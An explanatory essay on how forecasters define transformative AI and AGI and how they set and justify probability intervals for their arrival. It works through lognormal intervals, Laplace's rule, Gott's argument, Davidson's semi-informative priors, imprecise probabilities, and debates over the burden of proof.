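# How forecasters should set and justify confidence intervals for transformative AI timelines

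## What an interval for an arrival date says

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish forecasts of its arrival, called "AI timelines", because governments, funders and people choosing careers have to plan around some expectation. Some forecasters name a single year. Others give a range, such as an 80% chance of arrival between 2028 and 2058. A reader can then ask whether the range is too narrow for the evidence or too wide to be useful, and how the forecaster should justify each end. To judge this, the reader first needs to know what is supposed to arrive and what the two dates mean.

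### The event

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His first definition is the rough one above, with the agricultural revolution as an alternative yardstick. AI can meet his second, more detailed definition in any of three ways: by doing all the work of human scientists on a technology that goes on to drive such a transition; by doing, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016; or by powering surveillance, weapons or another AI-based technology that itself drives the transition. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Machines might, for example, be able to do most jobs for years before firms put them to work.

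Many readers take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than the definition describes. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much milder change. A forecaster who has the milder change in mind will give earlier dates, even if they agree with other forecasters about AI.

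Even a single author can use different definitions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. When he gives his own dates, the event is AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress. He presents both definitions as loose, but the second event cannot come before the first and might come years later.

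Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more common term, but its definition is less settled. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) counts AGI as having arrived once a system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. The judge in this test tries in good faith to unmask the machine. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

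The numbers in such definitions matter a good deal. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser described a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of occupations, and allowed it to cost up to 10,000 times as much as that worker. A system that matched the median worker in every occupation, at a hundred times the wage, would pass his test but could fail the institute's on both skill and cost. He warned that past forecasters might have been predicting "radically different things", which would leave no clear way to combine their dates. Forecasts about remote work have the same problem. AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs sounds similar to the full automation of remote work, but automating the last 1% of jobs could take years longer.

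The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the word AGI and uses a series of narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. A later one, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An interval for the Automated Coder is therefore about a change inside one company, which could happen well before a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, or without one.

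Forecasters also have to say whether a date is for when AI will be able to do something or for when it will actually do it. Astral Codex Ten uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. A reader who reads a capability date as the date of actual use could easily be off by a decade.

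The Forecasting Research Institute's question adds a further step, because the event is that more than half of its panelists *agree* that AGI exists. A panelist might expect the technology in 2045 and the agreement in 2050. This distinction has already caused trouble. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised the post and its report after a reader found an error about a question of this type.

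If event A cannot happen without event B, then B is at least as likely as A to happen by any given date, and B's median date can be no later than A's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts that appear to violate this rule by a wide margin. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked some of them when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the median date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

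Grace and colleagues do not know why this gap exists. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and respondents answered the occupations question after considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or as requiring adoption. The gap persists in the next round of the survey, which the researchers ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

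How a question is asked also affects the answer, even when the event is the same. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the year that matched a given probability, the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away. It was 34 years away among respondents who had to give probabilities for fixed years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of the field, lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. So if one forecaster says 2030 to 2050 and another says 2040 to 2120, nobody can tell whether they disagree until both have said what event they mean and, ideally, how their intervals were elicited.

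### The range

The waiting time T is the number of years from now until the event. A *probability distribution* spreads a total of 100% over the possible values of T. The *cumulative probability* F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t, and it never falls as t grows. A *quantile* is the time at which F(t) reaches a given percentage. The 10% quantile is the time at which it reaches 10%, the *median* is the 50% quantile, and an *80% interval* runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. The *mode* is the most likely time, where the distribution peaks. The *mean* is the average of all possible waiting times, weighted by probability.

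Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster gives transformative AI a median waiting time of 8 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 32 years. As arrival dates, these are 2034 for the median and 2028 to 2058 for the interval. The figures are an illustration that makes the arithmetic easy, and later calculations will come back to them. Note that 2 is a quarter of 8 and 32 is four times 8. That pattern fits a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. Because that curve is symmetric, the 10% point lies below the median by the same ratio as the 90% point lies above it. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 4 ÷ 1.2816, or about 1.08, and everything else follows from it:

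| Waiting time | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| 2.5 years (mode) | 14% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 8 years (median) | 50% |
| 14.4 years (mean) | 71% |
| 20 years | 80% |
| 32 years | 90% |
| 50 years | 95% |
| 100 years | 99% |

The mode is 8 × e^(−σ²), about 2.5 years. The forecaster could truthfully name 2029 as the most likely year, even though that year has only about an 8% chance and the event has an 86% chance of coming after the mode. Published forecasts also have most of their probability after the most likely year. One distribution that Forethought reproduces peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030.

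The mean is 8 × e^(σ²/2), about 14.4 years, because a small chance of a very long wait adds a lot to an average. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports a much larger gap between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey. When respondents were asked in how many years they would be 90% sure that machines could do every task, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000.

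A forecaster who gives this interval puts a 10% chance on arrival within two years and a 10% chance on no arrival within 32 years. The dates in between are not equally likely, and the midpoint, 17 years, has no special significance. Other ranges also hold 80% of the probability, such as "some time in the next 20 years". A reader who sees "80%" without the two quantiles therefore can't tell how the other 20% is split between earlier and later dates.

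The example is skewed to the right, with 6 years between the lower end and the median and 24 between the median and the upper end. Most arrival-date forecasts have this shape because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed indefinitely. In the 2023 survey, by Adamczewski's figures, the combined forecast for all tasks reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The AI Futures Project adds a reason specific to AI. Its forecasters expect computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly later on, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years at the late end.

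The floor holds only if the threshold has not already been crossed; otherwise, there is no waiting time to estimate. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of the 103 researchers in a small Cybernews survey said that AGI already exists, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

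A forecaster's range for the arrival date of transformative AI is a *credible interval*, though forecasters often call it a "confidence interval". An 80% credible interval means that the forecaster believes there is an 80% chance the date falls within it. In classical statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure for estimating a fixed quantity from a sample. If a statistician drew many samples and applied the procedure to each, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. That definition doesn't fit the arrival of transformative AI, which is a single event that nobody can sample repeatedly. When Muehlhauser gave 10 to 120 years as his 70% "confidence interval" for human-level machines, he was stating a credible interval.

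Both kinds of interval appear in the work of Grace and colleagues, and readers can easily confuse them. The 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the previous one, so the band around the average forecast was narrower. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because they had measured the average opinion more precisely, not because respondents agreed more. With a million respondents the band would be very narrow, but the average forecast could still spread the possible arrival dates over a century.

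### "Never" and "if"

A lognormal distribution assumes that the event will eventually happen, because its cumulative probability approaches 100%. Not everyone accepts that assumption. Playtech reports that 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said AGI cannot be achieved. A forecaster who thinks it possible may still allow for a permanent ban or a catastrophe that ends the research.

If q is the probability that the event never happens, the chance of arrival by time t is (1 − q) × G(t), where G is the distribution of arrival times given that the event does happen. With the running example as G and q at 10%, the 10% point barely moves, from 2 years to 2.1, and the median rises from 8 years to 9.3. But the cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it, so the interval has no finite upper end. With q at 5%, the upper end is finite but rises from 32 years to about 46. Whether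 the interval has a finite upper end can therefore depend on a difference in q that hardly changes the median. A forecaster who gives a finite 90% date has implicitly put the probability of "never" below 10%.

Some forecasters deal with this by stating dates on the condition that the event happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate because the Institute took the medians of separate answers. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, rather than in the headline year of 2050, and reaches 90% after 2100, if at all.

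A cut-off date has the same effect on the running example. Given that the event happens within 20 years, the median is about 6 years and the 80% interval is about 1.8 to 15 years. The upper end of the interval has fallen by more than half, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

Other conditions concern the state of the world and are easier to overlook. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which predicted when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. Members of the AI Futures Project admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that they had been unclear about this. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical delays, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They now forecast what happens if progress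 goes as fast as is technically feasible.

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs the probability that the condition holds and a second distribution for when it fails. Suppose the running example assumes no slowdown, the forecaster thinks this assumption is 70% likely to hold, and a slowdown would double every waiting time. The chance of arrival within 8 years is 50% without a slowdown and 26% with one, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 26%, or about 43%.

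## Choosing a starting distribution from the time and effort already spent

The interval of 2 to 32 years used so far was only an illustration. To set a real one, a forecaster can start with a *starting distribution* (a "prior" in statistics), meaning the probabilities they would give to different dates before looking at how AI works or how fast it is improving. The simplest version uses only two facts. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and on the stricter definitions they have not succeeded yet.

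### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same reasoning works for a run of failures. A forecaster can treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and initially assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

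For a given p, the chance that n years in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance that n + m years all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of m more failures after n failures so far, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is what remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

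Counting from 1956 to 2026 gives n = 70, so the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. The median wait is 71 years (2097), and the 80% interval runs from about 8 years (2034) to 639 years (2665). The longest wait in that interval is 81 times the shortest, compared with 16 times in the earlier illustration. The most likely single year is next year, because success in any later year requires failure in every year until then. The mean wait is infinite.

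The weak point is the assumption about p. In 1956, with no failures to count, the formula would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. After 70 years the trial length hardly matters, and monthly trials still give 12%. But the excessive optimism of 1956 remains in today's figure, because the rule lowers the probability only in response to past failures. It leaves out other reasons for doubt that a forecaster could have had in 1956, such as knowing that ambitious research usually takes decades.

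### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

A method that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 gives almost the same numbers without using yearly trials. Gott assumed that the moment at which someone observes a process is not special, so the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is then an 80% chance that the fraction is between 10% and 90%, so the remaining time is between one-ninth and nine times the time so far. For a search that has lasted 70 years, that is about 8 to 630 more years, with a median of 70.

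The *Lindy effect* is the related idea that the longer a book or an institution has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Its usual mathematical form is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of something reaching twice its current age is the same at every age. Davidson (2021) discussed this property in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* and pointed out that Laplace's rule becomes one version of the Pareto distribution when the trials are very short.

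He thought the property unreasonable near the start of a project. It implies that research that has failed for one year is as likely to succeed in the next year as research that has failed for 30 years is to succeed in the next 30. He also imagined someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for another month, ignoring that most buildings last far longer. Reasoning from elapsed time works better once something has lasted much longer than anyone expected, because its age is then stronger evidence than people's earlier beliefs.

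Gott's argument also depends on what the observer is assumed to be randomly sampled from. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the report, argued that more people think about AI timelines as AI gets closer. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of them live during the last doubling. With a doubling every ten years, the median wait for a random member of this group is 10 years, and the 80% interval is about 1.5 to 33 years. The two facts about AI's history don't determine whether to sample people or moments, but the choice changes the median by a factor of seven.

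### A lower chance in the first year

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on the time, researchers and computing power spent on AI, and on whether AGI had arrived. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive, given that it hasn't yet. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost. He kept Laplace's trials but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, the start date, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. He called the result a "semi-informative prior" because these choices draw on common sense and the history of other technologies, but not on the details of AI.

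If the chance in the first trial is 1/γ, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is

1 / (γ + n/α)

where α is the number of "virtual successes". The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule, which works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Laplace's rule has γ = 2 and α = 1. With α kept at 1, the chance of success within m more trials is m/(γ + n + m − 1).

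To choose γ, Davidson looked at several *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the search for AGI. He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. After allowing for fields that failed, he conservatively estimated a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of effort, which implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Famous mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170, though he doubted that solving one resembles building AGI. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

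Applied to the 70 years up to 2026, these choices give:

| Chance in the first year | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 71 years | 8 to 639 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 169 years | 19 to 1,521 years |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 369 years | 41 to 3,321 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 years | 119 to 9,621 years |

After 70 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Starting with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 reduces this to 2.6%, mainly because the chance was low to begin with. The chance for the first ten years would have been 3.2%, so 70 years of failure lowered the ten-year chance by only about half a percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lowered it from 91% to 12%. The record of failure is therefore a good argument against expecting quick success, but it doesn't justify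 a chance close to zero. A forecaster who gives 1% has to argue that AGI looked extremely hard from the beginning.

Changing the first-year chance multiplies both ends of the interval by the same factor, so the ratio between them is 81 in every row. That ratio depends on α, the number of virtual successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives an example in which a forecaster starts with a 1-in-100 chance per trial and sees 100 failures. With one virtual success the chance falls to 1 in 200, and with ten it falls only to 1 in 110. A small α suits a forecaster who has little idea how hard the problem is. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, uses half a virtual success. It gives a 6% chance within ten years, a median of 211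 years and an 80% interval of about 16 to 7,000 years. The upper end is about eleven times the one from Laplace's prior, although both priors are standard ways of representing ignorance. Davidson preferred values of α between 0.5 and 1.

The start date affects the forecast much more under Laplace's rule than under a low first-year chance. Suppose serious attempts began only in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable to a very large buyer. Laplace's rule then gives a 27% chance of AGI within ten years instead of 12%, while a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 3.0% instead of 2.6%. If the count includes the thousands of years people have been trying to automate their work, Davidson argued, an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one, because far fewer people were making far less progress. When he weighted the years by population,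 economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 added up to a few hundred modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was between 1% and 7%.

The method cannot represent every belief. With one virtual success, the 90% point is always nine times the median wait. A forecaster who is 90% confident of AGI by 2100, 74 years away, would need a median of about 8 years, but 70 years without success put the median at 70 years or more. A forecaster with good reason to expect AGI by a particular date should use a different distribution, as Davidson recommended.

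### Counting effort in place of years

A year in which tens of thousands of people worked on AI probably contributed more toward AGI than a year in which a handful did. If effort matters more than time, the forecaster can count researcher-years instead of calendar years. If the next ten years will hold as much effort as the past 70, they count as 70 more trials, and the chance of AGI within those ten years under Laplace's rule rises from 12% to about 50%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it rises from 2.6% to 16%.

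Total effort doubles in a decade if it grows by about 7% a year, which is slower than the 11.4% that Davidson preferred for the growth of AI research, based on counts of peer-reviewed papers over 20 years. But he rejected this way of counting. If total effort keeps doubling every decade, each decade contains as much effort as all the decades before it, so Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of success in the next decade, even after a thousand years of failure. The method also concentrates the probability in a short period, and he saw no reason to think success much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

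His preferred trial was a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He based it on a common economic model of research, dA/dt = δLAᵠ, in which A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects research productivity. If φ is below 1, as the evidence from other fields suggests, A is proportional to a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in effort raises the technology level by a fixed percentage. If each such rise has the same unknown chance of bringing AGI, so does each 1% increase in effort.

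When effort doubles every decade, there are about 70 of these trials in the next decade and 490 since 1956, and Laplace's rule gives 12% again. The same history of effort therefore supports either 50% or 12%. A forecaster gets 50% by assuming that a million more researcher-years bring AGI equally close at any stage, and 12% by assuming that each doubling does. Davidson counted percentages because nobody knows the required effort to within a factor of ten, or even a hundred. This is a good reason for preferring 12% to 50%, although it depends on a simple model of how research works.

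On this clock, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year. Growth raises the forecast only if it is faster than the rate the forecaster assumed when choosing the first-year chance. Davidson assumed 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Since AI research was growing at about 11%, the central chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. With 21% growth it would have been 11%.

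He also treated each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system as a trial. This amount had grown quickly because hardware was getting cheaper and companies were spending more, so many trials would fit into the years before 2036. The forecast therefore depended on future spending and on how much computation matters compared with research. He assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate using this method was 15%. With his most favourable assumptions, even a first-year chance of 1 in 3,000 gave 8% by 2036, compared with 0.5% when he counted years.

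### What Davidson concluded in 2021

Davidson combined the clocks in a *mixture*, a weighted average of their probabilities. In his central case, he started with 30% on each clock and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights according to how well each option had predicted the failures to develop AGI up to 2020. If one option had given an 80% chance of AGI by then and another 1%, equal starting weights would become about 17% and 83%.

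The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. When he chose several inputs pessimistically at once, he got 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and when he chose them optimistically, he got 18% and 35%. The range of 1% to 18% describes the probability of AGI by 2036, not the arrival date. Epoch AI put the 10% point of his central distribution at about 2044 and its median after 2100. The 80% interval has no finite upper end, because the weight on "impossible" starts at 10% and grows every year that AGI doesn't arrive.

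These figures are out of date, because they start from the end of 2020 and use forecasts of effort from that time. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because the window would be five years shorter. By design, the method also excludes everything that AI systems have learned to do.

Karnofsky explained in *Forecasting transformative AI* that if people had tried and failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But if they have tried for only a few decades, the problem may still turn out to be easy, and the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. He used the figures to judge how much evidence a forecast of a near date requires.

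### Objections to the method

The inputs are subjective, and the most important one, the first trial's probability of success, is the hardest to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by estimating how often a serious research field reaches one of its central goals within 50 or 100 years, then working backwards to γ. The answer then no longer depends on whether a trial is a month or a year. Davidson also showed that forecasters can do without trials by treating the result as a distribution over the total effort required.

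Neither reply settles which past cases resemble AGI. The choice between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 changes the ten-year chance by a factor of six, and the evidence for either is a short, hand-picked list of technologies. A forecaster who uses this method should publish the reference class along with the interval and show how a different class would change the interval.

Another objection is that AGI may require several breakthroughs, so success was less likely in the first year than in later ones. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own run of trials. He left the chance of completing all of them within 100 years unchanged. With two achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%, because this model shifts probability from the earliest years to later ones. When the achievements had to come in a fixed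 order, the results after about 50 years were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

These models assume that nobody knows how many steps are left, and knowing the number changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose three independent steps remain, and researchers have worked on each for 70 years without success. Applying Laplace's rule to each step gives only a 0.2% chance of completing all three within ten years. The median wait rises from 71 years to 273, and the 80% interval becomes about 62 to 1,990 years. But independence is a very strong assumption. It implies that even if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 steps, the estimate for the last three would be the same. In practice, the tools that solve one problem often help with the next. A forecaster who moves the lower end of the interval later because several steps remain needs to show both that they do remain and that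 progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others.

### Sets of probabilities

One academic reviewer of Davidson's report objected to representing such deep ignorance with a single probability distribution. A single distribution gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and, by symmetry, to a coin whose bias is completely unknown, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which coin it describes. Averaging many distributions into one, as Davidson did, hides the same information. The reviewer also worried about "unknown unknowns" and events that would change the chance of success from one year to the next, such as the election of a government hostile to AI research.

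The alternative is to use *imprecise probabilities*, where the forecaster keeps a set of distributions and reports the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. For example, the forecaster might include first-year chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, count either years or researcher-years, and assume as much research effort in the next decade as in all the past. The chance of AGI within ten years then ranges from 0.9% to 29%. The ends of the 80% interval also become ranges. When the forecaster counts years, the lower end is between 19 and 119 years away, and the upper end is between about 1,500 and 9,600 years away.

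Using a set of distributions shows how little the forecaster knows, but the forecaster still has to choose which ones to include. Suppose they tried to avoid that choice by allowing every possible chance of success in the first year, while treating each year as a trial and keeping one virtual success. The chance of success in the next ten years could then be anything from 0% to 12.5%. The upper limit comes from the seventy years of failure so far, which do not raise the lower limit above 0%.

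Using a set of probabilities also makes decisions harder, because there is no single average to compare with the cost of acting. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit, and is worth 8 units if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. Equal weights on the four combinations above give an average chance of about 10%, so preparing is worth 0.8 units on average, which is less than it costs. Without weights, one common rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best option. At the lowest chance in the set, 0.9%, preparing has a regret of about 0.9 units. At the highest, 29%, not preparing has a regret of about 1.3 units, so the rule favors preparing. But this result depends entirely on the two most extreme members of the set, and adding or removing one could reverse it.

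The reviewer preferred a version of the rule that gives each distribution a weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. An extreme distribution with a small weight then has less influence, and as the forecaster becomes certain which distribution is right, the rule comes to agree with ordinary averaging. But the weights are also subjective, so the forecaster still has to justify much the same judgements. A single mixture is enough for someone who plans to act on average outcomes, as long as they also publish the separate distributions so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the weights.

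## Who has to justify a near date and who a distant one

Two forecasters who choose different starting distributions will each think the other has more to justify. Critics will tell a forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2036 that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and will tell one who rules it out for this century that nobody could know that. Both objections are about the *burden of justification*, meaning how much evidence a person must give for a claim about the date, and why.

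Forecasters can calculate how much evidence it takes to change a probability. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A Bayes factor of 4 turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds, or a 50% chance. Writers on AI timelines agree less about who has to supply the evidence. They have put the burden on whoever makes the unusual claim, whoever is confident, whoever expects a trend to break, or whoever would do more harm by being wrong.

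### The unusual claim

In 2021 Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Many people find such numbers too wild to believe, as he once did, and he tried to turn that reaction into arguments he could examine. He suggested that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very improbable, however good the detailed case for it. For example, almost none of perhaps millions of startups became anything like Google, so a founder who expects to do so has to explain what makes this startup different.

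For AI, one simple approach is to count centuries. Karnofsky claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI might replace humans as the main force in world events and create a galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the total is 1,000 to 100,000, so the starting probability that any one century is the most important is at most 1 in 1,000. If billions of years lie ahead, it is below 1 in 10 million.

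Karnofsky replied that some centuries are more likely than others to be a turning point. If humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive today are among the very earliest, which makes it more plausible that their time is one. For most of the past, populations were also tiny and technology hardly built on itself. If humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens. Karnofsky admitted that this was still about a hundred times lower than his own figure. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% requires a Bayes factor of about 176, and moving to 30% requires about 428. He listed other ways in which the present is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, but he didn't calculate how much of the difference they account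 for.

Even if they close none of it, the argument does little to rule out an early arrival date. Karnofsky's 15% to 30% is roughly the product of three probabilities: a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, a one-half chance that humans soon stop being the main force in the world, and a one-half chance that whatever replaces them can last for billions of years. Multiplying the first two gives 33%, and including the third gives 17%. A reader who finds 17% absurdly high can reject either of the last two estimates and still expect transformative AI by 2100.

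An argument from economic growth bears more directly on the date. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and AI of the kind Karnofsky described might raise that to 100% or more. If such a change were close, growth should already be speeding up, and in the most developed economies it isn't. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. His main answer was that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history. Whether fast growth counts as "unusual" therefore depends on whether the comparison covers 200 years or 10,000. He also cited a model of the longer record that projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he did not treat the projection as a forecast. The model handles the industrial revolution badly, and growth may have jumped between a few distinct periods instead of accelerating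 steadily.

People also point out that researchers have promised human-level AI before and been wrong. Karnofsky argued that one period of excessive optimism does not justify a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today. He relied on a historical review by Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led. It found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was more about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks.

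More recent predictions have also failed. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, cites AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would take over all radiology jobs by 2021, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Amodei's date was wrong, but Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is one company's figure about itself, but it shows that a forecaster who misses a date can be only a year or two early.

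Karnofsky's more general reply was that a habit of rejecting wild-sounding claims is dangerous, because some people will presumably live in the most important century and the habit would reliably lead them to deny it. How wild an early date sounds also depends on what it is compared with. It looks absurd when this century is treated as one of 100,000, but success in the next decade looks unlikely but fairly ordinary when AI is compared with other research projects that have run for 70 years.

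### The confident claim

In a 2013 essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser argued that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. His reasons were that experts tend to be bad at this kind of prediction, that nobody had found a trend that clearly led to AI, and that many events could speed up or slow down the research, from a breakthrough in neuroscience to the collapse of society.

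The rule excludes many starting distributions, because it requires a forecaster to give less than 70% to arrival within 30 years and more than 30% to arrival within 100. Laplace's rule, counted from 1956, passes with 30% and 58%. Davidson's central first-year chance of 1 in 300 fails when the forecaster counts calendar years, because it leaves a 79% chance that AGI is more than 100 years away. Any first-year chance below about 1 in 164 also leaves too high a chance of that. The illustrative interval of 2 to 32 years fails because it gives an 89% chance of arrival within 30 years. The rule against confidence therefore includes a view about the starting distribution, and Muehlhauser said that he had not explained his reasoning for it in detail.

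A forecaster has to justify being more confident than the starting distribution, and the absolute probability matters much less. Laplace's rule, for example, gives an 88% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next ten years and a 99.9% chance that it will not arrive next month. Nobody needs a theory of AI to hold these views, because any particular event is unlikely to happen in a given short period.

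In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the rule mainly against people who said AGI was decades away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that such errors happen because not seeing how to do something feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. The timing also depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and most people who offer a date are not among them. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have now, though by his rough estimate a single computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

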